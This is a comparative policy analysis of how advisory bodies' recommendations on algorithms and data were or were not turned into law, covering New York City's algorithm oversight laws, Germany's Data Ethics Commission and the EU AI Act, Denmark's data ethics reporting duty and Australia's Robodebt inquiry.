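The city's technology officials had resisted the idea at a hearing in October 2024. They said the Adams administration's AI Action Plan already dealt with bias, and that a new office might undo work in progress and overlap with the city's human rights commission (citymeetings.nyc, *Feedback on Introduction 199*, 2024). Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member who sponsored two of the bills, replied after the vote that the plan was only "words on a page".

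The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. That deadline fits the bill as Gutiérrez introduced it, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 199* (2024), which was to take effect 180 days after becoming law. The 2026 budget provides $1.4 million for six employees, but in July there was no sign that the office existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). City Hall then told the magazine that the work was moving ahead, but Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had announced nothing further by the end of August. The other two laws give their tasks to the same office, so neither can have much effect until it is working.

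Critics also doubt that the laws are precise enough. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the council before the vote that the bills did not spell out the standards or criteria for audits. As in 2019, the hardest questions were left to an office that did not yet exist. But the new office can act against an agency's tool, a power the task force could not agree to recommend.

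### A binding law with little enforcement

New York's experience with hiring software suggests that legal duties alone will not be enough. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses software to help choose candidates must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Employers that break the law face civil penalties. The law is not evidence of the task force's influence, because it applies to private employers, which were outside the task force's remit.

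The bias audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 28 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law does not set a minimum or require the employer to stop using the software. The law's effect therefore depends on whether employers publish honest results and whether anyone checks them.

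The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which also mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on companies. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring software in that period, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the companies they examined.

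Two complaints in two years are weak evidence that employers were complying, because the system makes complaints unlikely. Applicants usually learn about the software from the notice that employers must give. An employer that ignores the law will probably not give the notice either, so rejected applicants won't know they have anything to complain about. To find such employers, the department has to investigate without waiting for a complaint.

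The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won proposed a separate AI oversight office inside the department, with its own complaints portal. The new office for city agencies could face the same problem, since people cannot complain about a tool if they do not know an agency used it on them.

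### Failure or delay

| The task force's advice, 2019 | What followed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A central office to guide agencies | An algorithms officer from 2019 to 2022; a new office under Local Law 188 | Budget for six staff, but no announced launch by the end of August |
| Reports on the most important systems | Annual reports under Local Law 35 | In force, but incomplete |
| An online portal for questions and comments | A similar platform under Local Law 188 | No formal process at the time of the state's follow-up audit |
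| Checks for unequal effects on different groups | Voluntary risk assessments; compulsory standards under Local Law 193 | Standards depend on the new office |

The task force failed to give the council what it had asked for, which was procedures that agencies could put into practice. It mostly recommended that somebody else design them. The abandoned ADS Cards show that its members were capable of more. City officials withheld information the members needed, and the law gave the members no way to get it.

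The task force probably delayed disclosure reform. The sponsors removed the requirement for a public list from Vacca's bill in December 2017, and the council did not pass a law requiring a similar list until December 2021. For the first two years, the city could answer demands for a list by pointing to the task force. But the delay might have happened anyway. Officials had opposed Vacca's original bill, and the unanimous vote in 2017 was for the weaker version, so the council might have passed nothing without the compromise.

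The evidence that the task force influenced the 2025 laws is moderate at best. The closest match is the public portal, where the task force wanted people to be able to "submit questions or comments" about specific decisions. The summary of the office bill in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) describes a platform for "comments and questions by the public about a specific algorithmic tool". But this is ordinary language for a complaints website, and neither of the council's announcements of the GUARD Act mentions the task force. Gutiérrez's stated reason for legislating was that the AI Action Plan was voluntary. The 2023 state audit had also drawn attention to the lack of common standards.

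An indirect link through the reporting law is easier to document. Testimony listed by BetaNYC (2021), a civic technology group, shows that the council discussed Koo's bill and the task force at the same oversight hearing. Gutiérrez's 2024 bill then amended the reporting law so that the new office would compile the annual reports. The council's frustration with the task force therefore probably contributed more to the later laws than the task force's advice did. The compulsory standards and powers of correction are also closer to what the dissenting members wanted than to the consensus they signed. Richardson, who edited the shadow report, now advises City Hall on technology, including AI.

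## Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the European AI Act

While New York's task force argued about which systems to cover, a German commission was considering the same question. Angela Merkel's government set up the Data Ethics Commission on 18 July 2018 and asked it about algorithmic decisions, artificial intelligence and data. The commissioners replied that AI is only one kind of algorithmic system and raises much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. In their opinion of 23 October 2019, they called for a European regulation on all algorithmic systems, with stricter rules for more harmful ones. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, also has levels of risk, but it covers fewer systems than the commission proposed, and most of its detailed duties did not come from the commission.

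Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist in Cologne, chaired the 16-member commission. The other members included the president of the Federation of German Industries, the head of the consumer federation vzbv, the federal data protection commissioner Ulrich Kelber, and Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission. The commission met for at least two days every month, according to the computing journal FIfF-Kommunikation (2020). Specialists from different fields used the same words for different things, and the government's one-year deadline left little time to resolve this.

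The commissioners made 75 recommendations, 35 on data and 40 on algorithmic systems. Unlike the German driving commission, they called for a specific law, with the working title Regulation on Algorithmic Systems.

### The criticality pyramid

The commissioners called a system's potential for harm its "criticality". It increases with the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. Criticality can also depend on who runs the system, since people can hardly avoid the state or a company that dominates its market. The criticality pyramid has five levels, and the duties accumulate from Level 2 to Level 4.

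| Level | Potential for harm | Rules the commissioners suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the general quality rules for any product |
| 2 | Some | A notice that an algorithm is in use, a published risk assessment, information for supervisors, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Also publication of the factors, their weights, the data and the decision model; possibly a live connection for constant supervision |
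| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

The software in a drinks machine would be at Level 1, software that sets each person's price according to their profile around Level 3, and certain autonomous weapons at Level 5. Many of the measures were optional, so a legislator could follow the pyramid without requiring a licence for any system.

In *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel trace the commission's idea to the computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft. They had already sorted decision systems into five classes by how much damage a wrong decision could do and how easily someone could correct or reconsider it.

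The industry association Bitkom objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that the commissioners treated algorithms as risky in themselves, and that attributing a potential for harm even to a drinks machine's algorithm would not increase trust in digital technology. But Level 1 imposes no new duties, so the manufacturer would only have to establish that its machine belonged there. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch raised the harder problem that thousands of systems already existed and several of them might fall between the categories (Meyer, 2019, *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*).

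### One loan application under both systems

Suppose Anna asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. A program trained on past loans estimates a 12 per cent chance that she will not repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent. A wrong refusal would harm her, but she could try another bank, so the program would probably be Level 3 under the commission's criteria. A credit agency's score that most banks used would more likely be Level 4, because it would affect her applications at most banks.

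At Level 3, the bank would have to tell Anna that it used an algorithm, and it might need approval before using it. It would also publish a risk assessment with the program's error rates, so anybody could find out if the program wrongly refused 50 of every 1,000 reliable borrowers in one group and 100 in another. Anna could ask how the program worked, even if a loan officer had signed the refusal, and perhaps also why it had rejected her. If the program made a mistake, the bank would be at least as liable as if an employee had made it. At Level 4, the credit agency might also have to publish the weight of each factor in its score.

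Under the AI Act, the outcome depends first on whether the program counts as AI. The act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, decisions or other output. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The bank's program learned from past loans, so it counts as AI. The act lists programs that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. It also bans some practices, including some kinds of social scoring, but the bank's program is not one of them.

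The developer must then manage the program's risks, examine the training data for bias, document the design and make human oversight possible. The developer checks its own compliance and registers the program in an EU database. The bank must assess the program's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It must tell Anna that it is using the program and, if she asks after a refusal, explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank sends the assessment results to an authority but need not publish them, so Anna might never learn about the two error rates.

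Another bank might score applicants with a points table that its staff wrote by hand, giving 40 points for a steady job, 30 for no missed payments and 20 for savings, and refuse anyone below 60. This could be just as unfair to Anna. The commissioners would have judged both the table and the trained program by the harm they could do, but the AI Act probably does not cover the table.

Other laws fill part of this gap. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely heavily on it. The commissioners had asked for the law on this point to be clarified, and the court did so. From 20 November 2026, rules under a 2023 consumer credit directive also let applicants demand an explanation and a human review if automated processing of their data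 played a part in the credit assessment.

### From five levels to two, then four

Four months after the German opinion, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for an EU law. It mentioned the German commission's call for a five-level system but proposed only two categories. The Irish research institute IIEA explains in *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* that an application would be high-risk only if it was both in a risky sector, such as health or transport, and put to a risky use. Developers of other AI could follow voluntary standards. IIEA thought this approach lacked nuance and would leave many risks without new rules.

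The German government told the European Commission that it wanted more than two risk levels, according to Heesen and colleagues. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published in April 2021, had four.

| Subject | German opinion, 2019 | White paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All algorithmic systems | AI | AI, defined very broadly | AI that infers how to produce its output |
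| Levels | Five | Two | Four | Four, plus separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Simple hand-written rules | Covered | Unclear | Many covered | Excluded |
| How a system gets its level | General criteria for potential harm | Sector and use | Mainly lists in the law | Lists, with exemptions for minor tasks |
| Check before use | Approval possible from Level 3 | Prior assessment of high-risk AI | Mostly by the developer | Mostly by the developer |
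| Explanation for the person affected | Yes, in certain cases | Not among the main requirements | No | Yes, for many high-risk uses |

This sequence is fairly good evidence that the German pyramid influenced the number of levels. The European Commission knew about the model but did not adopt it, the German government asked for finer distinctions, and the next text included them. But others also found two categories too crude, and the two extra levels could have come from any of the critics.

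The members also had their own links to Brussels. Nemitz worked there, and Wendehorst co-wrote the European Law Institute's *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper* (Schneider, Clément and colleagues). These contacts make it plausible that the German commission influenced the EU, but an EU official could also have brought ideas to the commission.

A simpler explanation for the timing is that Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, had already promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. She made that promise in July 2019, three months before the German commission published its recommendations. AlgorithmWatch expected the recommendations to reach the European level soon, partly because von der Leyen is German. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank close to the technology industry, feared they would, and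 said this would give the world a blueprint for failing in the digital economy.

Wendehorst's July 2021 presentation, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, is the fullest comparison of the proposal with the German commission's opinion by any of its members. She said "many points" from the opinion had been taken into account, including the risk-based approach, the broad notion of AI and supervision by existing sectoral authorities. But she warned that a similar pyramid "with similar colours" should not distract from important differences. The proposal gave affected people no individual rights or explanations and left most checks to developers. As co-chair of the German commission, she had some reason to see its ideas in the proposal, so the differences she listed are more convincing than the similarities.

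During negotiations, the legislators added the right to an explanation, which brought the final act closer to the German opinion. But they also narrowed the definition of AI that Wendehorst had called "extremely broad and flexible", and so excluded many of the simple systems that the German commissioners had deliberately included.

### The European expert group as a rival source

The High-Level Expert Group on AI has a better claim to the content of the duties. The European Commission appointed its 52 members in June 2018, a month before the German government created its own body. They came from universities, companies and campaign groups. In April 2019 they published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which they had revised after more than 500 public submissions. The guidelines contain seven requirements:

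- human oversight, so that people can make their own informed decisions and step in when necessary
- robustness and safety, including protection against attacks
- respect for privacy, with proper governance of the data
- transparency about what the system does and why
- fairness towards different groups of people, including equal access
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability for the system and its results

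The AI Act made human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency duties for high-risk systems, under much the same names. Accountability corresponds to the duties to keep documents and logs. The act covers the other two requirements less fully. Developers must look for bias in their data, but the act sets no general standard of fairness, and it leaves environmental goals for most systems to voluntary codes.

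The group also wrote an assessment list, a voluntary questionnaire for developers to check their own systems. One question is whether they have provided a "stop button or procedure" for safely aborting an operation. Under the act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The similar wording is strong evidence that the list influenced the act, although industrial machines had emergency stops long before either text.

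Official documents also give more credit to the expert group. The European Commission's impact assessment for the proposal dates the preparatory work from the group's creation in 2018. The memorandum accompanying the proposal describes the requirements for high-risk AI as derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The act's recitals cite the guidelines and summarise all seven of their requirements, but do not mention the German commission. However, the European Commission had appointed the expert group, so it had a reason to credit the group's work.

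The expert group may also have contributed to the risk levels. In June 2019, four months before the German opinion, its members published a second report that recommended distinguishing several classes of risk, with a stronger regulatory response to greater risks. However, they did not set out a pyramid or attach duties to each class.

The idea of banning some systems likewise came from both the German commissioners' Level 5 and the expert group. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that the ethics guidelines had lost the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out some uses of AI altogether. The group's June report then called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of citizens, which is closer than Level 5 to the act's ban on social scoring.

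### The influence of product safety law

European product safety law explains much of how the act works. Long before 2018, manufacturers of machines, lifts and medical devices had to assess whether their products met legal requirements, often by following technical standards, and mark those that passed. Medical devices already had several risk classes. Heesen and colleagues point to ISO 26262, a car industry standard for electronic systems with four levels of safety requirements. European officials were therefore familiar with grading rules by risk.

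The act applies the same method to AI. A developer assesses the system, marks it as compliant and monitors it after sale. An outside body must check the system mainly when other product law already requires an outside check, as it does for many medical devices, or in some cases of biometric identification.

The proposal's origin in product safety law also helps to explain why the 2021 text gave Anna no rights. Product safety law deals mostly with the manufacturer, whereas the German commissioners had recommended placing most duties on the operator, in her case the bank. Under the proposal, the developer had to give information to the bank as the program's user, but neither company had to give Anna an explanation.

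### Recommendations in other laws and on paper

Much of the German commission's advice covered subjects that the AI Act does not, or went further than the act. Some of it appears in other laws.

| Recommendation | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk assessments (49) | Some operators must assess effects on fundamental rights, but need not publish the full result | Weakened |
| Approval of systems with significant potential for harm (54) | Mostly assessment by the developer | Mostly omitted |
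| Live supervision of the most harmful permitted systems (41) | No such duty | Omitted |
| Lawsuits by consumer associations (64) | The AI Act joined the list of laws that associations can enforce through collective actions | Partly carried over |
| Criminal ban on re-identifying people in anonymised data (20) | The Data Governance Act of 2022 forbids it to those who reuse protected public-sector data | Narrowed |
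| Rules for data trusts, which manage people's data for them (21) | The same act requires data intermediaries to be neutral | Carried over through another law |
| Messaging services that work with one another (23) | The Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires this of the largest services | Carried over through another law |
| Product liability for digital products (75) | A 2024 directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026 | Carried over through another law |
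| Liability for autonomous systems as for employees (74) | No general EU rule | Omitted |
| A national centre of expertise on algorithms (56) | None by 2021; a 2026 government bill proposed one at the Federal Network Agency | Delayed |

The evidence of influence is weak for most of these laws. The European Commission had its own data strategy and its own reasons for regulating large platforms. The members of the Data Ethics Commission acknowledged that the EU was also reviewing product liability while they were writing.

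The most detailed assessment is *Evaluierung* (2021), in which the consumer federation vzbv followed up ten areas of advice two years after the opinion. It welcomed the proposed rules on documentation, data quality and data intermediaries. But it concluded that both the European Commission and the German government remained well short of the recommendations, apparently under strong pressure from business. It particularly regretted that the government was not pressing in Brussels for risk assessments to be published.

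The federal data protection commissioner, Kelber, was also disappointed. In *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), his office, the BfDI, hoped that the recommendations would guide federal data policy. It later told the Bundestag that the commission's more ambitious proposals had hardly entered Germany's data strategy. Both Kelber and the head of vzbv had served on the commission, so neither organisation was a neutral judge of how well the government had followed the commission's advice.

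On one point, vzbv was stricter than the commission. It complained that the draft Digital Markets Act would force only the largest companies to open their services to competitors. The commissioners had recommended this kind of unequal rule, with stronger duties for companies with larger market shares. The final act requires large messaging services to open to competitors, but not social networks, which the commissioners had also named.

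vzbv may have helped to keep the advice alive. In vzbv's *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission*, it turned the opinion into a list of tasks for European legislators, including a duty for developers and operators to be able to explain how their systems work. The right to an explanation in the final act could owe something to such lobbying. Consumer and civil liberties groups across Europe were making similar demands, though, so the German opinion was at most one source among several.

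### The act in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to make clear when people are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. The German commissioners had similarly advised that people should always know they are dealing with a machine when they might mistake it for a human.

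The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the supporting standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law. Under this timetable, the bank does not yet have to assess how the program affects fundamental rights, and Anna has to rely on data protection and consumer credit law.

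Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards. The European Commission's original deadline was April 2025, but the first public consultation on a draft, which covers quality management, began only in October 2025. Germany's standards institute, DIN, began a national plan for AI standards in 2019. Wolfgang Wahlster, a member of the Data Ethics Commission, headed its steering committee. The Data Ethics Commission recommended that the government support such work, and vzbv welcomed the government's involvement.

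The standards matter because most developers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems. A developer doesn't have to follow the standards, but if it follows one that the European Commission has formally recognised, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The act does not specify how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable. If the standards do not specify it either, the developer of Anna's credit program will have to decide whether 50 wrongful refusals in one group and 100 in another is an acceptable difference.

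## What separated advice that was carried out from advice that was not

The FAA turned its task force's advice on drone registration into a binding rule in 25 days. Almost five years passed between the German Data Ethics Commission's opinion and the European AI Act, and other advisers had more influence on the act. The table compares these cases with the others, including the 1973 committee on personal records. Each time shown is the interval between the final report and the first rule or order that followed, whether or not the report caused it.

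| Case | Mandate | Client | Client's authority | Precision of the advice | Time to first rule | Outcome | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEW committee, 1973 | Harms, safeguards and redress | Health secretary | Own department only | Draft code | 17 months | Law for federal agencies | In force |
| German driving ethics rules, in German law | Ethical guidelines | Transport minister | Could propose a bill | Mixed | 4 years | Law, narrowed | In force |
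| The same rules, in EU vehicle approval | None from the EU | None in Brussels | The European Commission could set approval rules | One clause ready to copy | 5 years | Law | In force |
| British Law Commissions | A legal framework | Government vehicle unit | Government could propose a bill | Close to statutory text | 2 years 4 months | Law | Enacted, but no vehicle can yet be authorised |
| Drone registration | Which drones, and how | FAA | Could issue rules, though not for many hobbyists | Numerical | 25 days | Law | In force |
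| Drone privacy | Voluntary practices | Commerce Department agency | None | Heavily qualified | No federal rule | Largely symbolic | Voluntary |
| Pentagon AI principles | General principles | Defense Department | Could issue orders | General | 4 months | Internal orders | Rewrite ordered |
| New York task force | Working procedures | City Council and mayor | Could legislate and give orders | Low | Same day | A short-lived post, then laws with weak links to the advice | New oversight office not announced as open |
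| German Data Ethics Commission | Algorithms and data | Federal government | Could only lobby for an EU law | Detailed | Almost 5 years | Partly law, mostly from other sources | High-risk duties postponed |

### Seven explanations

Clients who could issue orders acted fastest. The FAA, the Pentagon and New York's mayor all acted within four months, while advice that needed a legislature or the EU took between 17 months and about five years. But the power to issue orders did not guarantee much of a result. New York's task force delivered little, even though the mayor could have ordered most city agencies to disclose their software. The health secretary of 1973 had no power over other departments' files, but Congress enacted much of his committee's draft. Whether the client wanted to act mattered at least as much. The FAA had announced compulsory registration before it set up its task force,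 and the British government had asked for a review that would help bring automated vehicles into use.

Advice already worded like a rule was easier to use once officials were drafting one. They could copy the 250-gram threshold or the ban on weighing personal features almost word for word. But German drafters left out the ban on offsetting victims, which was just as easy to write down, and Congress did not enact several drone privacy practices that needed little rewriting. Vague advice is easier for governments to accept. The Pentagon could accept five general principles quickly because they did not rule out any weapon. But when a government does accept precise advice, more of it ends up as a duty.

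Lack of access to information best explains New York's failure. The task force could not design procedures for systems that the city would not name. Other bodies succeeded despite large gaps in their knowledge. The drone task force had no data on what happens when a drone hits an aircraft engine, but its threshold still became law. Advisers seem to need inside information to write procedures for particular systems, but less of it to set a general threshold.

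The deadlines advisers were given explain little about whether their advice was carried out. The drone task force had a month and New York's task force had 18 months, while the British commissioners took more than three years to write a report that led to an act. Time pressure on the people who receive the advice may matter more. Congress was about to end its session when it passed the Privacy Act, and the FAA wanted its rule before Christmas. However, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its weapons directive, and no new text had been made public when the deadline passed.

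Industry's views on a law help predict what it will leave out more than whether it will pass. Businesses objected to the cost of the 1973 committee's code, and Congress exempted them. The EU passed the AI Act despite complaints from industry, but left most checks to the developers. Some omissions had other causes. The German commissioners disagreed about counting victims, which probably explains the gap in the 2021 act better than lobbying does. Industry also did not always get its way on the details of a rule. The FAA overruled Wing, one of the best-connected drone companies, on how drones should identify themselves.

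The EU spread one German clause across its member states, but German drafters had already narrowed it. Negotiations among more governments can narrow a text further. For example, the collision requirements in the January 2026 draft of the UN rules do not mention personal characteristics. Rules can also spread without an international body, as when several countries adopted a 250-gram threshold for drones.

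Enforcement helps explain whether advice changes anybody's behaviour, but not why a government adopts it, because enforcement comes after adoption. New York City's law on hiring software imposes clear duties, but the city received two complaints in two years and found few violations on its own.

### Getting adopted and lasting

Advice was most likely to be adopted when the client already meant to act and officials had a text they could copy. How long it lasted depended more on how hard it was to undo. New York abolished the post of algorithms officer in 2022 without a vote, and a single presidential memorandum reopened the Pentagon's directive. The city's reporting law has lasted longer than that post, and the Privacy Act is almost 52 years old. The fastest successes in the table are among the least secure because governments can cancel orders as quickly as they issue them.

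Legislators can weaken a statute without repealing it. The European Parliament postponed the dates for important parts of the AI Act in June 2026, according to Computerworld's *Udskyder* (2026). Under Britain's act, no vehicle can be authorised until ministers and Parliament finish the rules.

Support for a rule from outside the responsible agency also helps. A court struck down drone registration for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. Police, security agencies and commercial operators had reasons to support it. New York's algorithms officer had no comparable group of supporters.

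### Research on larger numbers of commissions

The political scientist Thomas Wolanin studied 99 American commissions, from Truman's presidency to Nixon's, in *Presidential Advisory Commissions* (1975). He concluded that presidents had mostly used them to develop and win support for policies, and seldom to avoid acting on a problem. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), another political scientist, Jordan Tama, compared several dozen American commissions on national security and interviewed people who had worked with them. He found that commissions set up after a crisis led to more reform than others. His finding fits the Privacy Act, which Congress passed after Watergate, but not the British act, which followed no comparable crisis.

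Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard examined British public inquiries for the Institute for Government, a research organisation, in *How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change* (2017). Of the 68 inquiries they counted since 1990, parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six, so in most cases Parliament had not checked systematically whether ministers kept their promises.

Even a complete count of adopted recommendations can mislead. Suppose a commission makes 20 recommendations, and the government carries out 16 that ask for guidance and training but ignores four that would have changed the law. The adoption rate is 80 per cent, although none of the adopted recommendations binds anyone. The commission could have raised the rate by asking for less, and ministers can raise it by appointing members of their own parties, a practice that Hesstvedt documented.

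### The duty to respond in the National Research Act

In 1974 Congress made it harder for a minister to ignore advice. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. The National Research Act of 1974 created a commission to recommend protections for research participants. In 1976 Congress also assigned the commission a study of the effects of making research plans public, in the *Health Research and Health Services Amendments of 1976* (House of Representatives, 1976).

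The act set out what the health secretary had to do with each recommendation:

1. Publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 60 days of receiving it, and invite comments.
2. Decide within another 180 days whether the proposed action was appropriate.
3. If it was not, publish that decision with adequate reasons. If it was, act "as expeditiously as is feasible".

The secretary could refuse any recommendation but was legally required to respond to it. Most of the commission's main reports led to binding rules, though some took much longer than others to do so.

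| Subject | Commission's report | Final federal rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on fetuses | May 1975 | August 1975 | Under 3 months |
| Prisoners | October 1976 | November 1978 | 2 years |
| Boards that review research | September 1978 | January 1981 | 2 years 4 months |
| Children | September 1977 | March 1983 | 5½ years |
| People in institutions for the "mentally infirm" | February 1978 | None | Proposed in November 1978, never completed |

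The 180-day deadline applied only to the secretary's decision. The act set no date for finishing a rule, so the department could agree that action was needed, propose a rule and then let the proposal lapse, as it did with the one on people in mental institutions.

The commission's best-known text, the *Belmont Report*, set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The department accepted them as a statement of its policy, and research review boards still use them. Fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted common rules on human research in 1991, building on the 1981 regulations.

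Another body in the same department had no such protection. Under the 1975 rules, the government could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal. In 1979 the board advised that such research could be acceptable under certain conditions. The secretary never acted on the report, and the board lost its funding in 1980. The rules still required its review, so the government could not fund this research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

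The contrast suggests that the duty to respond helped, but the commission had other advantages. The department already had power over the research it paid for, and had issued its own regulations on human subjects weeks before the act passed. The Tuskegee scandal made it politically risky to do nothing. And the commissioners often wrote in terms that officials could turn into regulations. The FAA's task force had similar advantages, and the agency adopted its rule without having a duty to respond.

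Later advisers on the same subject had less success. Ambrose (2016) reports that a National Academies committee urged the government not to revise its rules on human research until a new national commission had considered them. The government published the revised rules in January 2017 without waiting for a commission.

A duty like the one in the 1974 American act would have been most useful where a government dropped advice quietly. It would have required the German transport minister to publish a reason for dropping the ban on offsetting victims. Such a duty cannot guarantee that the reason is honest or detailed. It would also have done little for New York's task force, which made few concrete proposals for anyone to refuse.

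### Denmark's data ethics reports

The nine cases in the table suggest that advice is most likely to be carried out when the client intends to act, the text is ready to copy and the cost to industry is low. They also suggest that statutes last longer than orders. Two cases outside the table can test these findings.

In 2018 the Danish government appointed an expert group on data ethics to advise on how companies could use data responsibly. One of the group's nine recommendations that November was that companies should describe their data ethics policies in their annual reports. This recommendation was specific enough to write into company law and cheap for companies to comply with, so based on the pattern, we would expect it to be carried out quickly.

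Parliament adopted the duty on 26 May 2020, 18 months after the report. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven (Krav om rapportering af dataetik)* (2020) requires large companies to describe their data ethics policy and their work on the subject, or explain why they have no policy. A supermarket chain that studies its customers' loyalty-card purchases might have to disclose its policy, but the law does not limit what it may do with the data. The adopted text does not name the expert group, but the group probably influenced it, because the duty closely matches an unusual recommendation and was adopted soon after the report.

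The duty to report on data ethics has lasted less well than the pattern predicts. In 2025 the insurance industry complained about having to report under two sets of rules. The business ministry replied, in Folketinget's *Høringsnotat vedrørende lovforslag om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2025), that the requirement was a special Danish rule that no EU directive demanded, and promised to consider the complaint in a later reform. The provision was still in force that December, as was Erhvervsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om indberetning til og offentliggørelse af årsrapporter m.v* (2025), an order that rests partly on it.

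By August 2026 officials had drafted an order removing the duty to report on data ethics, at least for banks. *Høringssvar til udkast til ny regnskabsbekendtgørelse* (2026), from the banking association Finans Danmark, supports the draft and says it should mirror changes to the law that covers other companies. The bill containing those changes should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2026), from the farming and food industry group Landbrug & Fødevarer. If parliament passes the bill and it removes the duty, large companies will have reported on data ethics for six financial years.

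Denmark's duty on companies to report on data ethics is under threat because the EU is simplifying company reporting, and a requirement that exists only in Denmark is an obvious candidate for removal. The ministry and the industry groups did not argue that data ethics was unimportant. EU rule-making helped the German accident clause spread, but it has worked against this national rule. Denmark imposed the duty on ordinary companies by statute and on banks by a regulator's order, so if both disappear together, the statute will have protected the advice no better than the order did.

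Companies may keep their policies without the duty. Some evidence comes from sustainability reporting, where the EU has already relaxed its demands. *Ny analyse* (Gelbjerg-Hansen, 2026) describes an analysis by the Danish professional association Djøf, which found that several companies had reduced their green ambitions after the change. Several also said the work had become part of their ordinary business.

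### Australia's Robodebt recommendations

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had advantages most earlier advisers lacked. It could compel people to testify and hand over documents, it was investigating a national scandal, and it reported to a government that had promised the inquiry and could propose legislation.

*Automated decision-making*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, explains that Australia's welfare agency used averaged tax data between 2016 and 2019 to claim debts from people on benefits. Suppose a casual worker earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income looks like A$500 a fortnight, even in the months when she earned nothing. The system would treat some of her benefits as overpaid and demand the money back.

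The commission's report reached parliament on 7 July 2023. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way for people to seek a review. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, it also recommended that agencies say on their websites that they automate decisions and explain in plain language how the process works. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the commission wanted a body to monitor automated decisions.

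More than three years later, Australia has no such framework. Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that the government agreed in 2023 to consider one. Its public consultation, held from November 2024 to January 2025, drew more than 40 submissions. The Attorney-General's Department was still "considering" a framework in August 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*.

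In July 2026 the government listed the framework among five AI safety priorities and gave the Attorney-General the task of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. But in September The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards. Both reports can be right, because the government has promised to develop a framework without committing to particular protections or a date.

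Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, tried to speed things up by introducing a bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose automated decisions, let humans override high-risk ones and give people a quick review. OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no progress after that day. Such bills rarely pass without government support.

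Agencies need no new law to put a notice on a website, so a shortage of parliamentary time cannot explain the whole delay. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a check of 23 agencies that had authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews, only four disclosed that they did so. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them.

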